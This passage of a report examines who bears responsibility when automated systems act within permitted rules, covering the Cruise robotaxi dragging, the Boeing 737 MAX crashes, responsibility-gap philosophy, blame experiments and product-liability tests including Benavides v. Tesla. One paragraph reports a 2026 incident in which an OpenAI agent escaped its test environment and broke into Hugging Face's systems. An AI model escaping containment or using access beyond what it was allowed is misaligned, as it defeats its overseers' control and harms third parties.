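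Several errors led to the wrong response. Just before impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the laser scanners, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software didn't register that the car had arrived. About 1.8 seconds after hitting her, the car drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. It made its final stop seven seconds later, after a mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggered a fault response. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

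Better sensing would have prevented this mistake, but the rule was also at fault. When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, yet it could still let the car drive on if the impact seemed to be from the side. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

Road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven only a little over 5 million. A hazard analysis could have revealed the problem much sooner by examining what might happen if the car moved after a collision. California had given Cruise its permits through a process that relied heavily on manufacturers' own certifications.

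#### The recall and the fines

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes the car's response after the collision as one that could increase the risk of injury. The new software would have kept the car still in the same situation.

The fines were for something else:

| Authority | Fine | Reason |
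|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Cruise had not told it fully about the accident |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Cruise's accident reports left out the dragging |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 | Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, several times the total of the fines.

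Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The staff didn't mention it because they planned to play a full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. This finding is hard to reconcile with what Cruise admitted to the Department of Justice ten months later.

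The law firm was also in a difficult position because its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), who studies the law of automated driving, noticed that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The firm left the safety of the cars to engineers, and Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its review. The public therefore has a detailed record of who said what to regulators, but not of who approved the pull-over rule.

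Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. The company dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). False reports deserve punishment, since regulators can't correct a dangerous rule they don't know about. False reports are also easier to prove than bad engineering judgement, because an official can compare a report with a video, whereas no regulation said how a driverless car should behave after hitting someone.

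### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX's automated flight-control software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it was not AI. The case is still relevant because Boeing greatly widened one of those rules during development without fully reassessing the danger.

The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

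In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed two kinds of measurement to agree, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the second measurement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so a false reading from one sensor could trigger it. If the pilots corrected the tail and the false reading continued, MCAS could start again five seconds later. Boeing had limited the size of each movement but not the number of movements. The delivery robot's entry for reversing has the same weakness. Two uncorrected movements could take the tail close to the end of its range.

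Boeing considered this acceptable because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. It had not tested how a crew would cope if the false reading also set off several other warnings. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, approved the aircraft in March 2017. It had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, without knowing that it now worked at low speeds. Most pilots therefore didn't know MCAS existed.

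On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, about 12 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

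A sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight soon after take-off on 10 March 2019, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots cut the power to the tail's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but at high speed they couldn't move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and acts only once each time they show the nose too high.

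The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure ran the main US inquiry and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report blamed commercial pressure, faulty assumptions about pilots, concealment and Boeing's influence over its own oversight, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

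#### The prosecutions

Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot. He had dealt with the FAA over training and asked it to leave MCAS out of the manuals. He discovered the low-speed change during a simulator session in November 2016 and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors accused him of then hiding the change to save Boeing money on training. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of all four fraud charges after deliberating for less than two hours.

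The case against Boeing lasted much longer:

- In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion in return for a postponed prosecution. Airlines received $1.77 billion of this and the victims' families $500 million. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million.
- In May 2024, after a panel had blown out of another MAX in flight, the Department of Justice found that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December.
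- In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, though he doubted that the agreement did enough to hold Boeing to account.

As in Cruise's case, the charge concerned what the company had told a regulator. No court tried Boeing for raising the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. He later paid a $1 million fine for misleading investors.

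### How the cases compare

| | Uber | Cruise | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in choice | Delay emergency braking, and never brake hard just to soften a crash | Pull over after a side impact, even if the car may have hit a person | Let one sensor trigger repeated movements of the tail |
| What it relied on | An attentive operator | Nobody being under the car | Pilots responding within seconds |
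| Outside review | None | State permits, based largely on the company's certifications | FAA approval, with much of the checking delegated to Boeing |
| Harm | One death | Serious injuries to one person | 346 deaths |
| Consequences for the company | A settlement with the family, and no charges | A recall, a suspension, about $2.1 million in fines and a settlement | A 20-month US grounding, billions of dollars in payments and a dismissed criminal case |
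| Consequences for individuals | The operator convicted | The chief executive resigned, and nine executives dismissed | The chief executive dismissed, and one pilot charged and acquitted |

These cases were chosen because a built-in choice mattered, so they can't show how often such choices cause accidents. They also leave out accidents that similar choices prevented. Nobody knows, for example, how many rear-end collisions Uber's one-second delay avoided. All three companies answered mainly to US authorities, and all three accidents were serious enough to produce long public reports. Two prosecutions over false statements are too few to establish that courts generally punish concealment more than bad design. Civil courts do judge designs directly, as they have in lawsuits against Tesla, but Uber and Cruise settled before a court could judge theirs.

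### Does the blame fall on the nearest person?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a human operator who had limited control over it. In a 2019 paper, she called this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

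Tempe fits this description well. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although she had no say in the braking rules, the disabling of the Volvo system or the decision to leave her alone in the car. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably have been expected to respond instantly. But she was partly to blame, because she had time to prevent the crash and was looking at a phone when her job was to watch the road. Uber could be at fault too. One of her lawyers told the court that there was "responsibility involving everybody here", including his client, 12News reported.

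The Cruise case doesn't fit, because the car had no operator, the person most likely to be blamed. Staff in Arizona monitored the fleet remotely, but the authorities didn't single them out. Cruise tried to direct attention to the Nissan's driver, with some justification, since the police found that driver "most at fault". Cruise's senior managers still faced consequences.

At first, the Boeing case followed the pattern of blaming operators. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing emphasised that an existing checklist covered the problem, and some American commentators blamed poorly trained foreign pilots. But the official investigations put much more weight on the design, and in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian Airlines deaths and agreed not to blame the pilots. Forkner may have been a scapegoat, as his lawyers argued, but he wasn't flying either aircraft. Prosecutors chose him because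 his messages to a colleague gave them written evidence that was easier to put before a jury than anything left by the people who had widened MCAS's limits.

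## Who is morally responsible when a permitted action does harm?

The person who is easiest to convict may not be the one who most deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that sometimes nobody deserves blame when an autonomous machine does harm, but they were mostly thinking of machines that learn new behaviour after people start using them. A machine with a fixed list of permitted actions is different, because somebody decided in advance what it could do.

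### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of an autonomous learning machine lack that control and foresight.
3. The machine can't be responsible either, because it makes no sense to blame or punish it.

If all three are true, a machine can do something for which we would blame a person, and yet nobody deserves the blame.

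In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This division no longer works when a machine rewrites its own rules during use. Matthias imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Matthias also pointed out that a machine can't learn by trial and error without making errors, so its maker has to permit some.

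*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied similar reasoning to war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He compared blaming its programmers with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery, but Sparrow thought blaming the commander became less fair as the machine made more of the choice. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear responsibility themselves.

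Sparrow then added the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. A reader who rejects this premise could accept that the gap exists and still consider using the weapons permissible.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, John Danaher cited psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. If robots cause more harm and neither they nor their makers deserve punishment, that desire has no proper target, a problem Danaher called a retribution gap. Insurance can compensate the victim without satisfying the desire to punish, and people may blame a scapegoat. But he allowed that blame might be "straightforward enough" for simple rule-following robots with a few creators and little autonomy. A robot with a short, fixed list of permitted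 actions is closer to that description than most of the machines in this debate.

### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that philosophers have used one name for several problems. The delivery robot could produce all four of the gaps they describe:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the robot still hit a motorcyclist |
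| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part to others | The engineer who set the 50-metre limit can't explain why the planner prefers that crossing |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision | The city relied on a supplier's confidential tests |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can act on it | The engineer assumes that safety is the test team's job |

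In their view, gaps in responsibility don't require learning software, since bureaucracies and companies produced them long before AI. A fixed list of permitted actions therefore doesn't remove the problem by itself.

They also describe how digital systems in public agencies have shifted discretion from officials who deal with citizens to programmers and data analysts, whose work is harder for the public to examine. Utah's list of renewable drugs similarly moved part of the decision from the prescriber to the people who compiled it.

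### The main replies

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that automated cars and military robots can act in a limited sense, but says they do so under human supervision. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult is supervising, so we blame the adult. He also thinks that someone who uses a machine they know to be dangerous and unpredictable is responsible for what it does.

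Nyholm thinks the hard question is which people are most responsible. He suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works. The answer to each question may be a different person or group. For example, the owner of a self-driving car chooses the destination, while the manufacturer determines how the car drives there. Nyholm also accepts that a real responsibility gap could open if people lost control of a machine completely.

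Calling someone a supervisor can hide how little control they have. After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla said that its customer was "always in control and responsible". The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. An investigator who asked, as Nyholm does, whose preferences the car follows would look to Uber's engineers as well as the operator. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* similarly divides responsibility for a weapon among people at different levels of the military hierarchy.

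The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich says that a commander controls an outcome if giving an order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and not giving the order would prevent it. A commander who sends a drone on patrol controls whether it exposes people in the area to the risk of being bombed, and has to answer for that risk, even without controlling whether the drone bombs a particular vehicle. Himmelreich compares this to a mountain rescue leader who orders a risky rescue in which a climber and a ranger die. The leader owes people an explanation even if the order was right. Whether the leader also deserves blame depends on other facts, such as what the leader knew about the danger.

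Other philosophers trace responsibility back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but chose to drink before driving. In a 1983 paper, Holly Smith discussed a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor didn't know the danger, but would have if he had read the latest issue of a medical journal. On this view, the decision to deploy a robot can make someone responsible for an accident months later, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable when they made that decision.

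People can also take responsibility for harm that wasn't their fault. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener has argued that people can voluntarily take responsibility for harm done by AI, which means accepting a duty to explain and apologise. This gives the victim someone to turn to, but it doesn't show that the volunteer deserves punishment, so Danaher's gap would remain. A company might also pay someone to take on the role.

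Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that responsibility gaps don't exist, because when a machine does harm, either nobody did wrong or some of the people who designed, built or regulated it deserve indirect blame. They think the real problem is a "control gap", in which people release a machine that is riskier than is morally acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had earlier compared robots to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, whereas people still disagree about the standards for AI.

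Recent writers have focused on how organisations behave. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, compares an AI agent with a scientist who is tempted to switch off a safety check so a simulation will finish. The scientist knows this could end their career, a risk the agent doesn't face. The consequences of a failure fall on people and institutions, so their responsibility has to affect the limits they set beforehand.

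DeBardeleben's main example is the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, and nobody had directed each one individually. But people at OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that commanders may use AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility. Commanders who do this remain responsible even though they refuse to accept it.

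### How a fixed list weakens the argument

A fixed list of permitted actions mainly weakens the premise that makers lack control and foresight. The list's author determines which actions the machine can select, though not which one it selects next. Matthias recognised a version of this in one kind of learning program, where the designer defines an "alphabet" of moves, such as "left" and "right" in a maze, and the program finds a useful sequence. He called this a minimal amount of control. A permitted-action list gives its author more control, because each entry has limits and applies only in stated conditions.

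If the robot dog's list of permitted actions had included only walking, the dog could have learned to walk more efficiently, but it could never have galloped into the child. If the list did include galloping, somebody chose to allow it, and the manufacturer could no longer claim that the machine had invented the gallop by itself.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues against the idea that a weapon can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Either the weapon is an agent and can be responsible, or it carries out decisions that people built into it. A fixed list of permitted actions supports the second description, since anyone can read it and see what the people who wrote it decided to allow.

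The author can also foresee the type of harm, though not when it will happen or to whom. Suppose that 100 robots each make 20 unsignalled crossings a day, and that one crossing in a million injures someone. The robots make 730,000 crossings a year, so the manufacturer should expect 0.73 injuries a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one injury within five years is about 97%.

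Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors in any particular case. That is true, but people can deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. A drunk driver can be blamed for hitting a pedestrian, for example, even though he didn't know which pedestrian would step into the road.

Himmelreich's definition of control also applies when the author writes an entry instead of giving an order. By allowing unsignalled crossings or leaving that entry out, the author determines whether people on those roads face a risk from the robot. This assumes that the enforcement layer works and that nobody else can add the entry.

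Someone who adds a broad entry such as "run code" to the list of permitted actions, like the makers of Matthias's learning machines, can't foresee most of the ways it might go wrong. That person is still responsible for permitting so much.

Disclosing a system's limitations can shift some of the responsibility to whoever deploys it. Sparrow thought that manufacturers who clearly explain a weapon's limitations are no longer to blame for them, because whoever deploys the weapon accepts the risk. Suppose the robot's manufacturer tells the delivery company that the 50-metre limit assumes drivers obey a 30 km/h speed limit. If the company then sends robots across a street where it knows drivers speed, much of the blame moves to the company. But disclosure wouldn't excuse a limit that was too dangerous to offer anyone, since the motorcyclist never agreed to the risk.

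### Harm without fault

Sometimes a careful author makes a reasonable choice and someone still gets hurt. Suppose that, after proper tests and an outside review, the manufacturer adopts the 6.2-second gap and requires a clear view of 103 metres. A motorcyclist then approaches at 150 km/h and covers the 103 metres in 2.5 seconds, while the robot needs 4.2 seconds to cross. It would be unfair to blame the author, who knew that some people speed, because a rule that protected everyone at any speed would stop the robot from crossing at all.

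We accept that some serious accidents are nobody's fault, and the same can be true when an AI system's permitted action does harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander did. Someone who set a reasonable limit on an AI system can likewise owe the victim an explanation and reconsider the limit without deserving punishment. But the manufacturer shouldn't be the only judge of what was reasonable, because it benefits from a lower standard of care.

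Responsibility is harder to judge when the harm comes from a combination of permitted actions. An agent might publish a user's files because its list allowed it both to read them and to post online, and the list's author may never have considered the two permissions together. Under tracing, the author's blame depends on whether they should have looked. If an afternoon's work with an ordinary testing tool would have revealed the combination, the author resembles the doctor with the unread journal. Even a thorough search will miss some combinations, and then nobody may be to blame for the first accident. But if the company learns about that accident and leaves the list unchanged, it won't have the same excuse for the next one.

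### When many people write the list

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, which Bovens applied to accountability, in a 1980 article about public officials. Thompson rejected two easy solutions, blaming whoever was at the top and blaming the whole group. He wanted to judge each person by what they caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely, and to examine their excuses one at a time.

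This works well if one engineer knew the 50-metre limit was unsafe and signed it anyway. It works less well if nobody made the decision as a whole. Suppose three reviewers agree that the robot should cross without a signal only if its camera reliably detects motorcycles, local drivers obey the speed limit and the far kerb is usually clear. They vote on each condition separately:

| | Is the camera reliable? | Do drivers obey the limit? | Is the kerb clear? | Would this reviewer allow the entry? |
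|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The procedure allows it |

The entry goes on the list although all three reviewers think it is unsafe. The philosopher Philip Pettit used votes with this structure to argue that we should sometimes hold a group itself responsible, as well as its members. Individual reviewers may still be at fault if they saw the result and said nothing. But in a large company, different teams might settle the three conditions months apart and never see the final entry.

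Shared editing rights make it harder to say who had control. Himmelreich's model assumes that no two commanders are in charge of the same area, but a manufacturer and a delivery company may both be able to edit the same list of permitted actions. If both must approve an entry, either company can block it, but neither can add it alone. If only one approval is needed, neither company can keep an entry off the list. Unless one of them can be sure what the other will do, neither has full control as Himmelreich defines it, even if the robot is perfectly predictable. Requiring both approvals is still better, because anyone who knowingly approves a dangerous entry could have blocked it.

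Danaher worries that large teams spread blame so thinly that no member deserves blame in proportion to the harm. But sharing responsibility doesn't have to reduce each person's blame. If ten people know that an entry will probably kill someone and all ten sign it without good reason, each may deserve as much blame as a single author would. More often, each person knows only a small part of what they would need to know to see the danger.

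A company can reduce this problem by making someone responsible for judging the whole list of permitted actions. Ghanem argues that people, not AI models, should have authority over the specification that other checks of a system rely on. If managers give nobody that job, they may deserve blame for running the work badly, even if no engineer deserves blame for the crossing. This is the strongest form of the claim that a responsibility gap is a failure to assign control, but it doesn't show that a particular manager foresaw a particular danger.

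### Is permitting harm less serious than doing it?

Whoever set the 50-metre limit might object that they only allowed the robot to drive into the road, and that the robot did it. Many people think that killing someone is worse than letting them die. The philosopher James Rachels challenged this view in 1975 with an example of two men who each want a young cousin dead in order to inherit money. One drowns his cousin in the bath, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches without helping. Rachels thought the two men were equally bad.

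But the author's objection fails even if Rachels was wrong, because "allowing" has two meanings. Philippa Foot distinguished failing to prevent something from removing an obstacle that was holding it back, as when someone pulls out a plug and lets the water flow. An enforcement layer that blocks every unlisted action is such an obstacle, and adding an entry to the list removes part of it. Someone who wrote a list of forbidden actions and never thought about escalators can more plausibly claim only to have failed to prevent an accident, although whoever put the robot into service still helped bring it about.

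Granting permission also tends to carry less blame when another responsible person decides whether to use it. A licensing office allows people to drive, but we blame the driver who speeds. The robot can't take blame from the author in this way, but a delivery company can if the manufacturer offers unsignalled crossings as an option and the company switches them on with a fair understanding of the risk. Similarly, a city that permits the robot leaves the manufacturer free to set stricter limits, so the manufacturer can't pass all the blame to the city.

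The author's intent still matters. Someone who accepts too large a risk is usually less wicked than someone who wants to hurt people, even if the same number are injured. But the author's carelessness can do far more damage than one driver's. In the example with 730,000 crossings a year, a limit that raised the risk from one in a million to three in a million would cause about one and a half extra injuries a year until somebody changed the limit.

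### Whom the public blames

Experiments show that people don't always blame whoever had the most control. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments with a total of 316 participants, who read about a runaway train carrying four miners. A repairman or a repair robot could divert the train, saving the four but killing another miner. Participants blamed the repairman more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. The public may therefore expect a machine to intervene where it would forgive a person for not intervening, which would be a problem for whoever left the intervention off the system's list of permitted actions.

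Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical fatal crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When one made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The Tempe crash was a real case in which both failed. Awad's team worried that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automated systems, but the participants read only short descriptions, while a jury would hear days of evidence.

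In two studies by Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021), the 3,559 participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't think the agents had minds. They also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved. This is close to the mismatch Danaher predicted. He also describes an experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy and less when it explained what it was doing. A manufacturer could exploit such reactions by making a robot seem more independent than its list of permitted actions allows it to be.

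Indirect harm can attract less blame than it deserves. In a 2009 study by Neeru Paharia and colleagues, some participants read that a drug company had raised the price of a cancer medicine from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read that the company had sold the medicine to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. Participants who saw only one version judged the company more harshly for raising the price itself, but those who compared both judged the sale more harshly. Similarly, someone who hears only about a robot's collision may overlook the people who set the limit on its actions, while an investigator who compares that limit with the alternatives would find those people harder to ignore.

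How people instruct a machine can also affect their own conduct. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in *Nature* in 2025. In the main task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only chose a general goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% were honest. The results suggest that people find it easier to get a machine to do wrong when they don't have to spell out what it will do. An engineer who must write "cross with no vehicle within 50 metres" has to face that choice more directly than one who tells the robot to deliver as fast as it can. However, none of the experiments involved a permitted-action list, and lying about a die is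 much less serious than endangering a pedestrian.

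## When is a badly chosen list a product defect?

Under product liability law, a court can order a manufacturer to pay for an accident because its product was defective, without deciding whether any engineer deserves blame. US law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plans, such as a badly wired camera. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger. A design defect is a flaw in the plans, so every unit has it. If the delivery robot's 50-metre limit is too short, every robot that follows its list correctly has that flaw. A victim would argue that the manufacturer should have written a shorter list or attached tighter conditions.

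### How US courts test a design

US states use two main tests, and Florida generally lets a victim rely on either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in any other way the manufacturer could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

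In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe the product should be. The test would probably cover a robot that drives through a shop window, but probably not a choice between 50 metres and 103 metres, because ordinary people have no settled expectations about how large a gap in traffic a pavement robot needs. The parties would then argue about alternative designs.

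The victim usually has to prove that a better design existed. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a victim can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps a pedestrian who has none of the manufacturer's test data.

### What the unsignalled crossing is worth

Suppose a small fleet of delivery robots has a 2% chance each year of causing an injury that costs $4 million. Removing the unsignalled crossing from the list would lengthen routes and cost $40,000 a year, but would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected saving is 1.5% of $4 million, or $60,000 a year. This exceeds the $40,000 cost, so a victim could argue that the longer list was a design defect.

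The general rule is to adopt the change if

*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*,

where *B* is its yearly cost, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of injury before and after, and *L* is the cost of the injury. With *B* at $40,000 and *L* at $4 million, the change is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance by more than one percentage point.

The manufacturer could also keep the entry with tighter conditions, such as the 6.2-second gap and the clear view from the hazard analysis. Suppose this costs $15,000 a year and cuts the chance of injury to 0.8%:

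| Choice | Yearly cost of the change | Expected yearly cost of injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 50-metre entry | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Keep the entry with tighter conditions | $15,000 | $32,000 | $47,000 |
| Remove the entry | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Both alternatives are better than the original list, so the victim could propose either. But a manufacturer that had already tightened the conditions would have a good answer to someone who wanted the entry removed, because removing it would cost another $25,000 a year and save only another $12,000.

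In a real case the two sides would dispute the probabilities, and small differences could change the result:

| Argument about removing the entry | Chance before | Chance after | Expected saving | Worth $40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's expert thinks the crossing is more dangerous | 3% | 0.5% | $100,000 | Yes |
| The original estimate | 2% | 0.5% | $60,000 | Yes |
| The manufacturer's expert thinks the crossing is safer | 1.2% | 0.5% | $28,000 | No |
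| The manufacturer's expert expects longer routes to cause other injuries | 2% | 1.2% | $32,000 | No |

The fleet's accident record is unlikely to settle this, because a fleet with a 2% yearly risk of injury has about a 90% chance of going five years without one, and a fleet with a 1.2% risk has about a 94% chance. The experts would have to argue from near misses, camera tests and simulations, most of which the manufacturer controls. They could also dispute the cost of the injury. At $2.5 million instead of $4 million, the saving is only $37,500, even with the original probabilities.

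A manufacturer takes a legal risk by writing such a calculation down. In experiments published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies for weighing the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. This is unfortunate, because a manufacturer that never compares the alternatives is more likely to choose a bad limit.

### Benavides v. Tesla

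The best-known US verdict on operating conditions concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Model S passed a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

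Tesla warned in the owner's manual that drivers should use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, "only on highways and limited-access roads", but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot's cruise control had a 45 mph limit on those other roads. The car could therefore tell the two kinds of road apart, at least well enough to apply a different speed. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator, and the car kept steering.

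In the terms used for the delivery robot, Tesla had stated an operating condition but left it out of the enforcement layer. The victims' lawyers argued that the software should have refused to engage on that road, which is known as geofencing. They pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked this way by 2019. The NTSB had also recommended in 2017 that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla didn't reply.

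The lawyers also criticised how Tesla monitored drivers. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, but he could restore it by pulling over, shifting into park and driving off again. One of their experts proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three lockouts. Like geofencing, this would have tightened the conditions on an action already on the list.

#### Would a shorter list have prevented the crash?

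Tesla's best argument was about causation. McGee admitted that it was his job to watch for stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The victims' experts conceded that restricting Autopilot to its intended roads wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car.

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida still let the design claim go to a jury. Tesla's design had to be a substantial cause, but it didn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. McGee had testified that he expected the car to avoid a parked vehicle, and the experts argued that Autopilot made drivers complacent. A jury could reasonably conclude that he would have paid more attention if the car had refused to steer itself on that road. Nobody could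 prove this with certainty, but the law requires only that it be more likely than not.

#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, Fortune (2025) reported. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the verdict as the first time a US jury had found a carmaker liable for a crash involving Autopilot.

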